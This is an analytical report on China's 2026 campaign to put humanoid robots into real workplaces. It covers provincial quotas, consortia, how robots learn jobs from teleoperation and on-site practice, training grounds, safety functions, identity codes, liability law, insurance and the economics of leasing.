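Some of the technical infrastructure already existed in the Huanxin Community (焕新社区), an open-source AI platform that SASAC launched in July 2025. By February 2026, Huawei and Unitree had joined, and the platform offered free public access to 2,200 Chinese-made computing cards and had collected more than 4,700 AI models and 1,200 datasets. By July 2026 it also had a section where companies could advertise use cases and look for suppliers, People's Daily (人民日报) reported. The models and datasets serve AI in general, so the totals don't show how much is useful for training robots.

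State-owned companies then formed another, more specialised group at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. The arms manufacturer Norinco leads this robot innovation consortium, which has more than a hundred members, according to 人民网's *中央企业机器人创新联合体正式组建* (2026). China Mobile's Hangzhou research centre described the telecoms company as a core member. The group published ten high-value scenarios. Some suit humanoids well, such as unstacking boxes at logistics centres and picking parts for car assembly. Others, including crop harvesting and high-altitude tunnelling, look better suited to specialised machines. Central state-owned enterprises seem to want many kinds of robot, so humanoids will have to compete with other machines for the work.

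On 2 December 2026 SASAC set up nine more consortia, in fields including robotics, drones and other low-altitude aviation, and quantum technology, Xinhua reported. That brought the total since 2019 to 32, led by 27 central state-owned enterprises, according to 科技日报. The robotics consortium may be the Norinco group, now with formal status.

### What was new in June 2026

The quotas were the biggest change. In MIIT's earlier AI programmes, provinces and companies usually recommended projects, and the ministry selected the best. For its 2025 AI innovation competition, MIIT told provinces to recommend no more than about 50 projects each and to respect companies' free choice (工业和信息化部, *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*, 2025). In June 2026, MIIT and SASAC set a minimum instead, so even a province with few good sites had to find 20.

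The eldercare pilot had already set minimum numbers. MIIT and the Ministry of Civil Affairs require makers of home-care robots to test each product in at least 200 households, and makers of robots for communities and care homes to use at least 20 sites. Those minimums apply to the makers' products, while the 2026 notice puts the obligation on the provinces and large customers whose workplaces would use the robots.

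The choice of ten provinces and municipalities was new for humanoids, but the central government mostly relied on places that had shown interest before. In the 2025 competition, MIIT had singled out Beijing, Shanghai, Shandong, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan because they offered supporting measures, and all six are among the ten.

SASAC's role as co-issuer matters more because it has authority over many potential customers. In 2023, MIIT could encourage factories to let humanoid robots in, but it had no direct authority over most of them. It had already taken a similar approach in the eldercare pilot by working with the ministry responsible for care homes.

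China Policy sees the quotas and the emphasis on repeating successful projects as signs of a "state-led scale-up mechanism" rather than another demonstration programme. This reading is reasonable, although MIIT had already promoted wider use of common scenarios in 2023. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* goes further and describes a move from "disparate efforts" to "national coordination", with a hard constraint on duplicate construction. The claim of a hard constraint is too strong, because MIIT and SASAC don't assign types of scenario to provinces.

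Earlier lists of scenarios also involved less commitment. In August 2025 the Chinese Institute of Electronics published a list of ten promising uses for humanoids, starting with loading, unloading and moving materials in factories. The list covered types of work but didn't require any employer to offer a workplace. Each row in the 2026 planning form must include the site's owner and the number of robots.

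Shanghai's April call for robot scenarios gave it an advantage in preparing its plan. Its districts had to submit recommendations by 15 June, about a week after the notice became public and two weeks before the plans were due. City officials therefore had an up-to-date list of robot makers and customers who already worked together. Because the listed scenarios were finished, some could probably go straight into the plan as candidates for expansion, which would help Shanghai reach its quota without adding many new workplaces.

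The deadline within the year was also new for humanoids, and it is probably the weakest part of the design. The eldercare pilot requires at least six months of trials for each robot in real homes or institutions, which is longer than the 2026 campaign allows between the plans and the final reports.

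## How is a robot supposed to learn a job in a real workplace?

Engineers teach a robot a job by training it on recordings of the task, letting it try, and correcting it until it rarely fails. These recordings are scarce, and MIIT and SASAC expect workplaces to supply more. Experiments from 2026 suggest that robots can improve on the job, but the best results came from larger groups of robots than a single workplace in the campaign is likely to have.

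### The missing record of physical work

Language models can learn from the text on the internet, which amounts to about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to an estimate cited by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). There is no comparable collection of data on joint angles, grip forces or the resistance of a plug as it enters a socket, so robot companies have to produce this data hour by hour.

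CAICT also cites a forecast of how much training data is needed. The forecast is based on a model with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and 1.1 trillion tokens of training data, or 20 per parameter. A robot that makes eight movement decisions a second, at three tokens each, for two useful hours a day and 300 days a year, produces about 52 million tokens a year. At that rate, about 21,200 robots would have to work for a year, together recording nearly 13 million hours. China shipped only 14,400 humanoids in 2025 by Xinhua's count, and CAICT puts the world's usable high-quality recordings at between a few hundred thousand and a million hours.

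The forecast is highly uncertain because its ratio of data to parameters comes from language models, and robots may need far more or far less data. It also assumes that every hour is equally useful. Ten thousand robots, the scale in the notice, would reach the total in a little over two years, but a robot that plugs in the same lead all day soon stops adding anything new. CAICT considers variety more important than volume for teaching a model to handle unfamiliar situations.

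Still, more data seems to help. The American company Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that its models' success rates rose steadily with the amount of training data. By April 2026 it had trained a model on more than 500,000 hours of recordings, and CAICT reports an average success rate of 99 per cent on tasks such as folding T-shirts and packing phones.

### Where the recordings come from

Sources of robot data differ mainly in how easy they are to expand and how closely they match what a robot does. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts recordings from real robots at the top and general images and text from the internet at the bottom. The lower layers are larger and cheaper to collect, but a robot can't act on them directly.

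In remote operation, or teleoperation, a person controls the robot with virtual-reality controllers, an exoskeleton or a second pair of arms that the robot's arms follow. The robot records its camera images, joint positions and commands, and sometimes forces. Because it made these movements itself, it can repeat them without any conversion. Every hour of data requires one robot and one operator, and someone must put the objects back after each attempt. CAICT cites a cost of about 275 yuan per usable hour in a large operation and several thousand yuan in a small one. *RDT2* (2026) adds that most such recordings come from orderly laboratories, unlike the places where robots will work.

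Motion capture records a person's movements instead. Camera-based systems are accurate but cost several hundred thousand to a million yuan and need a prepared room. Suits with motion sensors are cheaper and portable, but their position estimates become less accurate over time. With either system, software has to adapt the movements to a robot with different proportions and joints, and some detail is lost.

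People can also wear head cameras or do the task with handheld grippers that resemble a robot's hand. A set of equipment costs tens of thousands of yuan, and people can use it in an ordinary home or factory. A video shows where the hands went but usually not how hard they pushed. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) warns that directly copied human movements may exceed the limits of a robot's joints or make its arms collide. Handheld grippers avoid part of this problem because they record the movement of the gripper itself. CAICT says that companies that hire large numbers of casual workers to collect data run into clumsy movements, misunderstood tasks and too many recordings of the same scene.

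Simulation costs very little per attempt once engineers have built the virtual workplace. But simulated images differ from real camera footage, so a model trained on them may perform poorly on a real robot. *LEGS* (2026) presents a photorealistic simulator that generates training data for humanoids without anyone operating a robot remotely, so the difference may be shrinking. Physical contact is harder to simulate. *U-ARM* (2025) lists tasks with soft objects and a lot of contact among those that simulators still reproduce poorly. Pushing a flexible cable into a tight socket involves both.

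The campaign relies on the remaining source, robots that are already at work. CAICT rates it the most expensive and among the hardest to expand, but the recordings include real disturbances, failures and recoveries that nobody would think to stage. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) describes a small working example in which a robot scanned library shelves, saving staff 18.7 hours and collecting images that improved its own model. The library catalogue supplied the labels, so nobody had to label the images by hand. This is close to what MIIT and SASAC want, although the library robot only had to read book spines and didn't have to push anything into place.

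Developers usually combine these sources. They use the cheap ones to train a model broadly on objects and movements, and the expensive ones to train it for a specific robot and job.

### From recordings to movements

The part of a robot's software that chooses movements is called a policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a paper on robots made by AgiBot, writes the policy as π(A | o, g). The policy takes an observation o (camera images and joint positions) and an instruction g, and produces A, a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the sequence, takes new images and repeats the process.

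Many recent models learn to produce these sequences by removing noise, a method described in *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). During training, the software mixes a recorded movement a¹ with random noise a⁰ in some proportion w, giving (1 − w)a⁰ + wa¹. It then adjusts the model until it can predict a¹ − a⁰, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. When the robot works, the model starts from pure noise and follows its predictions to a usable movement. This lets it keep several good ways of doing a task separate. A model that averaged an approach from the left and one from the right might send the plug into whatever stood between them.

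Copying demonstrations isn't enough to teach a robot a job, because a small error puts it in a position that no demonstration covered, where it makes a larger error. So engineers let the robot work while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong, and they add the corrections to the training data. Ye and colleagues describe clothes-folding experiments in which further expert demonstrations helped less and less, while corrections continued to help.

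In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the average success rate across five tabletop tasks was 36.3 per cent after demonstrations and 81.0 per cent after human corrections. The robots then practised without further demonstrations or corrections, and the average rose to 97.3 per cent. After each failure, the software took about three seconds of recording from shortly before the attempt ended. It searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar-looking moments and trained the model more heavily on what those robots had done. With 16 robots in training, the success rate for packing a phone was 86.7 per cent with this search and 64.2 per cent without it.

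The task most like the battery job was to insert a charging plug into a power strip, disconnect a phone and put it down. Training with 16 robots raised success from 60.0 to 97.5 per cent in 120 trials on two other robots. People operating the robots remotely succeeded about 72 per cent of the time. This comparison makes the robots look better than they are, because a person plugging in the charger by hand would hardly ever fail. But it suggests that remote operators are poor teachers of precise insertion, and that robots can outperform them through practice.

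Wang and colleagues, most of them at AgiBot, kept people involved during practice. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. A second model learned from these results to estimate how promising an action was, and training shifted the policy towards actions with high estimates. Sixteen two-armed robots shared one policy for eight tasks, from restocking groceries to making tea, and reached an average success rate of 95 per cent. Practice usually took only a few hours.

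Judging by these results, a robot can learn a job between the campaign's June plans and November reports if the site is ready and the consortium has enough robots. Getting enough robots may be the harder part. The official example has ten, and in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, practice with eight robots made the policy worse on two of the five tasks, perhaps because they had too few successes to learn from. Each robot in the study practised for the same length of time whatever the size of the group, so a small group might have done better with more practice. Consortia with similar jobs could also pool their recordings.

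### Training a robot on the battery line

The example on the planning form, plugging test leads into battery packs, was realistic. The battery maker CATL announced in December 2025 that a humanoid was doing the same test at its Zhongzhou plant, according to Monika in *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing*. *CATL Unveils AI-Powered ‘Moz’ Robots in Battery Production* puts the robot's success rate in making the connections at over 99 per cent. The agencies probably had something like this in mind when they chose the example.

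The owner would first choose and prepare the workstation. Under the principle of minimal intervention, a factory might mark out a place for the robot, improve the lighting and link the robot to the test equipment. It would not change the connectors, because an ordinary robot arm could do the job if they were all replaced with one standard connector in a fixed position.

The factory would then form a consortium with a robot maker, a model developer and perhaps a supplier of grippers or cameras. They would have to define "plug in the lead" in measurable terms, such as the form's limits of half a millimetre and half a degree. For a plug 50 millimetres long, a tilt of half a degree moves the tip by about 0.44 millimetres, so with a half-millimetre position error as well, the tip could be almost a millimetre off. A robot that relied on its cameras alone might jam the plug, so it would probably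 need to sense the force of contact and adjust. The notice calls for consortia to record force along with position.

The members would also benefit from agreeing on who owns the results before recording starts. The factory may want to keep the finished skill from its competitors, but the robot maker earns most by selling it to them. As a compromise, the factory could keep the raw recordings and receive a share of later sales.

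Data collection could begin with head cameras or sensor gloves recording how the people who do the job now approach each type of connector and what they do when one sticks. Remote operators could then guide the robot through the task on a pack with the power off, to avoid the danger of practising with several hundred volts. A hundred usable hours would cost about 27,500 yuan at the large-scale rate that CAICT cites, and several hundred thousand at the small-scale rate. Zhang Haiwei, who founded a robot firm in Hangzhou, told Xinhua that the training data for a single application used to cost tens of millions of yuan. Zhang was praising a shared facility that the firm had moved into, and probably meant a much broader application.

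Once the robot could do the job passably, it would practise and collect its own data. In the tabletop experiments, people had to mark every attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. On a battery line, the test equipment can detect whether the lead has made contact, and the line brings the next pack by itself. But the line also has to keep moving, so the factory would probably give the robot a spare station or a quiet shift until it was fast enough.

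The finished skill package also has to run on the factory's computers. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots sent their images to a data centre over a dedicated high-speed link, and a typical attempt at packing a phone produced 1.58 gigabytes of data. A battery maker may not want video of its production line to leave the building. MIIT and SASAC ask for smaller, faster models and for robots that can work without a network connection, which would help.

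Before the robot entered regular use, the factory or an outside tester would check it against the targets. A short demonstration would prove little, because a robot that completes 100 operations without a failure could still have a true success rate as low as about 97 per cent. It takes about 300 operations in a row without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 99 per cent. At 15 seconds each, 300 operations take only 75 minutes, so the factory could easily repeat the test for each type of connector and again after a few weeks of wear.

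Copying the skill is easiest on the same model of robot at a similar station. The form's example stays within these limits because it involves repeating the job only within the same organisation. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policies worked on two robots that had contributed no data but were the same model as those that had. CAICT found that an AI model's performance drops considerably when developers move it to a different type of robot, so a battery maker that used another supplier's robots might have to repeat much of the training.

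### Nineteen failures a shift

The form's targets allow each robot about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift of 1,920 operations, or one every 25 minutes. If all ten robots in the example worked at the same pace, there would be a failure about every two and a half minutes.

The form's targets also don't quite fit together. It allows the robot to misidentify 2 per cent of what it sees, or about 38 errors a shift if it makes one identification per cycle. If every error caused a failed connection, the success rate could not exceed 98 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, the robot would have to catch and correct at least half of these errors in time, even if it did everything else perfectly.

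The cost depends heavily on who deals with the remaining failures. Suppose a worker needs five minutes to switch off the power, free the plug and restart the station. Nineteen failures would then stop the robot for about an hour and a half per shift. Ten robots would need about 16 hours of attention in an eight-hour shift, which is full-time work for two people. If the robots could resolve nine out of ten failures themselves, one person could look after all ten in less than two hours and spend the rest of the shift on other work. At this station, making the robots better at recovering from failures could therefore be worth more than raising first-time success by another half a percentage point.

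The work left for people would also be more awkward than the original job. They would approach the station only when something had gone wrong, perhaps with a plug stuck halfway in. The factory would need to make sure the power was off first, and to keep some workers in practice at a job they no longer did every day. MIIT and SASAC ask participants to summarise their maintenance and emergency rules at the end of the campaign, but don't tell them to write those rules before the robots start, which a sensible factory would do anyway.

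The robots will also break down sometimes. In the largest run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96 robots had a fault event between them every 22 minutes on average, mostly because of computer or network problems. These faults took up only 1.3 per cent of the robots' time. At the same rate, ten robots would have about two fault events in a shift, compared with about 190 failed connections.

### Training grounds and working sites

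Until 2026, China mainly tried to solve the data problem with training grounds, purpose-built facilities where robots and human operators produce training data. By the end of June 2026, more than 70 were open, and CAICT counted another 46 planned or under construction. They are in 18 provinces and municipalities, mostly around Shanghai, Beijing and the Pearl River Delta. Xinhua describes rows of humanoids picking up water bottles and scanning parcels while people in motion-capture suits fold laundry nearby.

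A typical large example, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, has 16 full-size replicas of workplaces and produces more than 6 million "data points" a year, according to the district government's announcement *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). The district does not define a data point, so the figure can't be converted into hours.

At a training ground, a robot can fail hundreds of times without stopping production. Staff can change the lighting, move objects and repeat a difficult step until the robot gets it right. Staff have less control at a working site, but the robot meets the problems that occur in real work, including worn connectors and impatient colleagues. One of Shijingshan's replicas is of a workshop at the state-owned carmaker FAW, so the campaign could give robots access to the real workshop.

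Training grounds and real workplaces work best together. CAICT recommends that robots practise at a training ground before they go to a customer, because few customers can tolerate many failures. A centre in Jiangsu already has replicas of a charging test for electric cars and of a station for packing battery cells. A robot could learn most of the battery job at a centre like this and then finish its training on the real line. CAICT expects training grounds to develop this way, with a central facility connected to many smaller sites in real workplaces.

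### The CAICT study and the notice

CAICT's study of training grounds came out in August 2026, two months after the notice. Its researchers began in April and used in-depth interviews and questionnaires with builders, operators, technology suppliers and users. They don't say how many took part, and they describe several of their counts as incomplete. CAICT led the work with a Shanghai humanoid robot company and a testing laboratory. The contributors included AgiBot and Galbot, which run their own data-collection facilities. These companies have an interest in presenting training grounds as essential, so the study is more convincing when it describes the grounds' faults.

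One fault is duplication, as training grounds tend to choose tasks that are easy to record and look good in a demonstration. In household settings, they repeatedly record robots folding clothes and tidying tables, but neglect harder jobs such as pulling tangled wet laundry out of a washing machine and hanging it up. Industrial settings appear in 86 per cent of the grounds, and nearly 40 per cent of those settings involve logistics or moving materials. Only about a quarter of the grounds cover emergency and other hazardous work.

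The notice should help with this, since factory owners will probably offer jobs they need done rather than tasks like towel-folding. Real sites also vary in ways that replicas don't. But the agencies prefer standardised work and let the participants choose the jobs, so the campaign may well favour factories and warehouses, as the training grounds do.

CAICT also found a large difference between what training grounds can record and what developers can use. The facilities already open expected to record on the order of ten million hours in 2026, close to the total in the forecast. Yet CAICT estimates that at most about a million usable hours exist worldwide. Some of the difference probably reflects optimism about facilities that have barely opened. The rest comes from poor recordings, inconsistent labels and the work needed to prepare data for training. Some training grounds never train a model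 on their own data, so they don't find out whether the data is any good.

Developers don't agree on how to check the quality of robot datasets. CAICT cites a finding by Alibaba's Qwen team that 81 per cent of the recordings from one type of arm in RoboMIND, an open dataset, failed a test of whether the commands matched the robot's movements. Ye and colleagues ran different checks on a selection from the same dataset and excluded less than 0.1 per cent of it. An industry standard for dataset quality that was due to take effect on 1 November 2026 may narrow the disagreement.

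The campaign's most useful answer to this problem is to test the robots in the workplace. If a consortium's data doesn't produce a robot that can do the job, the failure will show at the workstation, provided the owners test honestly. The number of hours recorded would then matter less than whether the robot can insert the leads.

The notice offers much less on data sharing. CAICT describes companies that each build their own data factory and regard their collection methods as a competitive advantage. Even when owners are willing to share, differences in sensors, robots and task definitions make their recordings hard to combine. MIIT and SASAC only encourage sharing, and their consortia could add more than a hundred new data owners, each with its own agreement. Data sharing is probably the most serious gap, because small groups of robots have the most to gain from other sites' experience.

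The agencies offer the training grounds even less help as businesses. A large one costs from tens of millions to more than 100 million yuan to build, and robots are the biggest expense. Simple recordings made without a robot sell for about 100 yuan an hour, and recordings from real robots sell for several hundred to more than a thousand. CAICT estimates that a facility that cost 50 million yuan would need more than three years to recover the investment, even if it sold all of its 100,000 hours of recordings each year. Prices are hard to compare, few specialised marketplaces exist, and it is often unclear whether a recording belongs to the site, the robot's owner or the person who did the work.

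If the campaign succeeds, it could make things worse for the training grounds. Robots at work would supply fresher and more realistic recordings, and CAICT warns that training grounds that only sell data would then lose their advantage. Operators are already looking for other ways to earn money, such as testing robots before delivery or training models for companies without their own facility. CAICT expects some weaker operators to stop offering the full range of services and specialise in one of these.

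## Who answers for accidents, and who pays for the robots?

A robot that trains on a working production line makes its mistakes near people. Under Chinese law, the maker is liable if a defect in the robot injures someone, and the site owner and any company operating the robot are liable for their own carelessness. It is much less clear how a court would apply those rules to a robot that a consortium had retrained after delivery. People's Daily's overseas edition (2026) wrote in *开启中国机器人的“作业模式”* that potential customers were afraid to use humanoids and couldn't afford them. MIIT and SASAC propose safety functions and insurance to address the fear, and leasing to address the cost.

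### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

An ordinary robot arm is bolted to the floor, so a worker can usually make it safe by cutting its power. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so it falls if someone cuts the power while it is walking. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that this fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the shutdown. A safety-equipment firm wrote the article, but the physics is not in dispute. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 70 centimetres releases about 410 joules, as much as a 21-kilogram sack dropped from two metres.

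Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, ranks falling as the first safety concern with humanoids. Yu Xiuming, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, also listed overheating batteries, limbs that hit people and robots that go out of control, according to 陈's *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了* (2026).

Even a robot on a wheeled base can tip over if it reaches too far with a heavy load.

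### The four safety functions

In the notice that 工信微报 published, MIIT and SASAC name four safety functions: collision detection, force limits, emergency braking and a "black box" recorder. The two agencies set no maximum force, stopping time or minimum period for keeping records.

A robot can detect a collision by comparing the expected torque in each joint with the measured torque. Unexpected resistance means the arm has probably hit something. At the battery station, a plug also meets resistance when it enters a socket, so the software has to distinguish a socket from a hand. Mobile warehouse robots avoid this problem by stopping when a person comes too close. Wise explains in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that this method doesn't suit humanoids, because their main value lies in touching things.

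Force limits restrict how hard the robot's arms can push, which makes contact less likely to injure anyone, but they don't protect people if the robot falls on them. They also restrict how much the robot can lift and how fast it can work, while the agencies want robots that can carry heavy loads for long periods.

Emergency braking is the hardest of the four for a legged robot. It is safer to have the robot crouch or sit before switching off the motors than to cut the power at once. But this takes time, and the arms must not keep pressing against someone in the meantime. It also relies on the balance software, which may be what has failed. The agencies don't specify which kind of stop they want.

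The black box records joint torque, motor temperature, the sequence of commands and sensor readings, according to People's Daily's overseas edition. After an accident, investigators could compare the commands with the movements. If the arm moved as commanded, they would look at the software or any remote operator. Otherwise, they would look at the motors and joints. But the records may not explain why a neural network produced a harmful movement, and the notice doesn't give an injured worker access to them. The robot's maker can probably read them most easily and may have the most to lose from what they contain.

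### A 29-character identity code

The notice also calls for better management of each robot's "identity card". These cards rely on a platform that MIIT's standardisation committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI launched in Beijing on 22 May 2026. The platform assigns each humanoid a code and tracks the robot from development to recycling. The Beijing Municipal Government's account of the launch, *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), is dated 10 June.

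The code has 29 characters. The first two identify the country, the next four the company, the next six the model, and the last 17 the individual robot. Dong Jian of the standardization institute told Chen that the technical side was easy but getting companies to agree was hard, since the leading makers already had their own codes. By the launch, the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the system also logs joint wear, battery status and AI training history. The training history could matter a great deal after an accident.

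The lifecycle-management standard behind the code bars any robot without a code from leaving the factory and requires every humanoid sold or used in China to be registered. Makers must recall robots immediately if they find a common defect. Repair firms need a qualification and must get permission to replace key parts, and nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot.

It is unclear how binding these rules are and which robots they cover. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes the code as mandatory for every humanoid. But Humanoid Guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot* reports that official numbering in Hubei will start only after national standards are released, and the June notice only tells participants to refer to the lifecycle standards. Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot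 a digital ID* describes a system for two-legged robots, but the campaign also includes wheeled and four-legged ones.

### Which standards are mandatory?

Under Chinese law, national standards marked GB are compulsory. National standards marked GB/T and all industry standards are only recommended. No standard written specifically for humanoids appears to be compulsory yet, despite the firm wording of the lifecycle rules. A robot maker that wants MIIT's support still has good reason to follow those rules.

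The committee released a national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI on 28 February 2026. More than 120 research institutes, companies and other organisations took part, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* (2026). It has six parts:

- common foundations
- the "brain", the "cerebellum" and computing
- limbs and components
- complete robots and their systems
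- applications
- safety and ethics

China's national standard system for humanoid robots is a plan for a set of standards, most of which still have to be written. 环球网 reported in *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) that the committee would next draft industry standards. In July it was still presenting research on a framework for the safety standards, according to 杨's (2026) interview with one of its officials. The campaign had already begun, so the first sites had to prepare without a finished Chinese safety standard for humanoids.

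International standards have a similar gap. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, dates from 2006 and was designed for fixed arms inside guarded areas. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable when standing still. The International Organization for Standardization is working on a standard for robots that need active control to keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, but lists it as a committee draft.

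Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* (2026) claims that the Chinese system has already "leapfrogged" the ISO draft, but this compares a broad plan with a draft of specific safety requirements. China's plan covers data, components and ethics as well as safety. The ISO draft covers only the safety of one class of robot, but it would be more helpful to a factory manager who wants to know how a legged robot should stop.

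Even the finished ISO standard would leave out some of the jobs in the notice. According to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* (2026), the record of the project to adopt it in Europe, the standard excludes underground use, explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites and dangerous loads such as molten metal. It would therefore mostly not cover coal-mine inspection or work at chemical leaks, which People's Daily's overseas edition gives as examples of "special" work and where replacing a person would prevent the most harm.

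### Who would be liable for an injury?

The notice sets no liability rules of its own, so ordinary law applies, mainly the Civil Code. This would be the case if, for example, a battery factory leased a legged robot from a service company and the robot fell on someone.

If that person works for the factory, work-injury insurance would normally pay for treatment and compensation, whoever was at fault. If the factory had failed to enrol the worker, it would have to pay the benefits itself. A visitor would not be covered and would need to claim against one or more of the companies.

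Under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, even if the maker was not careless. The injured person may instead claim against the seller, who can recover the money from the maker if the maker caused the defect. But the injured person generally has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Missing safety standards make it harder to decide who is liable for an accident. The 2018 version of the Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger, and a product that fails a national or industry safety standard is also defective. Without such a standard, the two sides in a dispute would have to argue about how often a two-legged robot can fall before it is unreasonably dangerous.

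The same law excuses a maker that can prove the defect did not exist when it put the product on the market, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences could help the maker of a robot that learns at work. If the consortium retrained the robot in September and it fell in October, the maker could blame the new training. It is also unsettled whether an AI model from a separate supplier counts as a product.

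The factory would be liable to a visitor if it was at fault, for example by letting people walk through the robot's working area or ignoring earlier falls. The service company would be liable for poor maintenance or careless operation. An employer is also liable for its employees' mistakes at work, which would include those of a remote operator. If several companies contributed to the injury, a court would divide liability by their share of responsibility, or equally if it couldn't determine the shares.

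A consortium can agree in advance which member reimburses the others, but it can't remove an injured person's right to claim compensation. The agreement would be useful because responsibility is likely to be disputed. Yu told a meeting at the platform's launch that the boundaries of responsibility were unclear for human–robot interaction, software updates and accidents, which made it easy for companies to blame one another. The identity code would show which robot was involved and who made it, but not who was at fault.

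The industry review *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* (2025) says that users of two-legged robots currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. That oversimplifies Chinese law, but it may describe what happens in practice, because the factory has to deal with the injured person immediately, while a claim against the maker could take years.

### What insurers cover

In October 2025, the insurer CPIC introduced China's first dedicated policy for humanoid robots in commercial use, according to (Re)in Asia's *CPIC rolls out China’s first dedicated insurance for humanoid robot applications* (2025). Its competitors Ping An and PICC followed in November. CPIC's policy covers damage to the robot, injuries to third parties and damage to their property. Customers can buy cover by the day, week or month, which would suit a short trial better than an annual policy.

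PICC sells similar cover. It insures several hundred humanoids for a rental platform in the Yangtze River Delta and will pay up to nearly 400,000 yuan per robot for repairs after a collision or a broken transmission, as 薛 (2026) reported in *人形机器人“上保险”*. But insurers have almost no past claims to base prices on. PICC starts from its experience with industrial and service robots and adjusts for the humanoid's safety, workplace and repair costs. Ping An has a clause that lets it review prices as losses occur. Premiums could therefore change considerably after the first few serious accidents.

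The online insurer ZhongAn's policy terms for damage to the robot itself, *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款* (2026), cover falls, collisions and operator error, but exclude design defects, cyberattacks and damage during installation or commissioning. The insurer can also refuse to pay if someone has modified the robot or replaced its original factory system.

These terms fit the campaign badly because a consortium is supposed to adapt the robot and keep improving its software. An insurer could argue that a retrained robot no longer has its original system, or that on-site training is part of commissioning. A site owner would be wise to get the insurer's written agreement before training begins. ZhongAn also requires operating logs and maintenance records with a claim, so whether the owner gets paid could depend on the data in the black box.

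Insurance against the AI's own mistakes is less developed. 章 (2026), a lawyer at the Chinese firm Han Kun, found no mature insurance in China for new kinds of AI liability and noted that some large international insurers had begun to exclude losses from AI. As of March 2026, no Chinese insurer was publicly known to have refused a claim because AI caused the loss.

### Buying or leasing a robot

Humanoid robot prices have fallen quickly. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of about 593,000 yuan in 2023, 260,000 yuan in 2024 and 167,000 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). Leju's Kuavo robots averaged 308,100 yuan in 2025. By June 2026, Unitree's R1 started at 26,900 yuan, and Noetix's Bumi, a small consumer robot, cost 9,998 yuan. Astribot's T1, meant for industry, started at 89,900 yuan.

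Average prices have probably fallen partly because of a shift towards smaller, cheaper models. Even so, a company that buys a robot now risks owning a machine worth much less a year later.

In an operating lease, the leasing company still owns the robot and bears that risk, and the customer pays a fixed rent for a limited period. With pay-per-use, the customer pays for the hours the robot works or the tasks it completes.

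A customer can compare buying with leasing by dividing the robot's expected loss of value by the months of use. If the monthly rent is higher than the result, buying is cheaper. The table makes this comparison for two cases. In the first, the owner uses the robot for a five-month trial, about the length of the campaign, and then sells it for half its price. In the second, the owner uses it for three years, after which it has no resale value. The comparison leaves out interest, insurance, maintenance and the cost of training the robot.

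| Robot and price | Break-even monthly rent, five months | Break-even monthly rent, three years |
|---|---|---|
| Astribot T1, 89,900 yuan (2026 starting price) | 8,990 yuan | about 2,500 yuan |
| Unitree, 167,000 yuan (average, first three quarters of 2025) | 16,700 yuan | about 4,640 yuan |
| Leju Kuavo, 308,100 yuan (2025 average) | 30,810 yuan | about 8,560 yuan |

A customer could reasonably pay a much higher monthly rent for a trial than over three years. If the T1 had no resale value after five months, the break-even rent would double to almost 18,000 yuan a month. A lease that includes repairs would be worth even more, especially at a site without robot engineers.

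Pay-per-use also moves the risk of poor performance to the supplier. In the official battery example, a robot that met its targets would make about 1,900 successful connections in an eight-hour shift. Over 250 shifts, the supplier would need about 0.19 yuan per connection to recover the price of a T1, or 0.65 yuan for a Kuavo, assuming either robot could do the job. If the robot made only half as many connections, the supplier would receive half the money. Suppliers will probably ask for a minimum payment until they know how well their robots work.

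### Subsidies in Shanghai and Minhang

Local governments pay part of the cost. Shanghai's plan for embodied AI, in force from July 2025 to July 2028, covers up to 20 per cent of the approved investment in an application project, up to 10 million yuan. Companies that sell or lease robots can receive up to 5 per cent of the contract value, up to 5 million yuan. The plan also offers 30 per cent of the cost of key research projects, up to 50 million yuan, and support for a city leasing platform (Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice, *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence*, 2025). In July 2026 Shanghai added up to 10 million yuan for using robots in real manufacturing settings, according to 中国电子报 (2026).

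The economic commission of the city's Minhang district set out the district's own subsidies in *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施* (2026). From March 2026 the district pays 30 per cent of the purchase price, up to 3 million yuan per company, when a company buys another firm's embodied-AI product, develops it further and puts it to use. A buyer would reach that limit with about 111 T1s or 32 Kuavos. The district also pays up to half the interest on a loan for one year and all of any guarantee fee.

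Minhang's scheme is for embodied-AI companies and organisations that support the field, so an ordinary factory may not qualify. A service company could buy ten T1s for 899,000 yuan, adapt them, claim back about 270,000 yuan and lease them to the factory. The factory's benefit would depend on how much of the subsidy the service company passed on through lower rent. The same project can't collect similar subsidies from both the city and the district.

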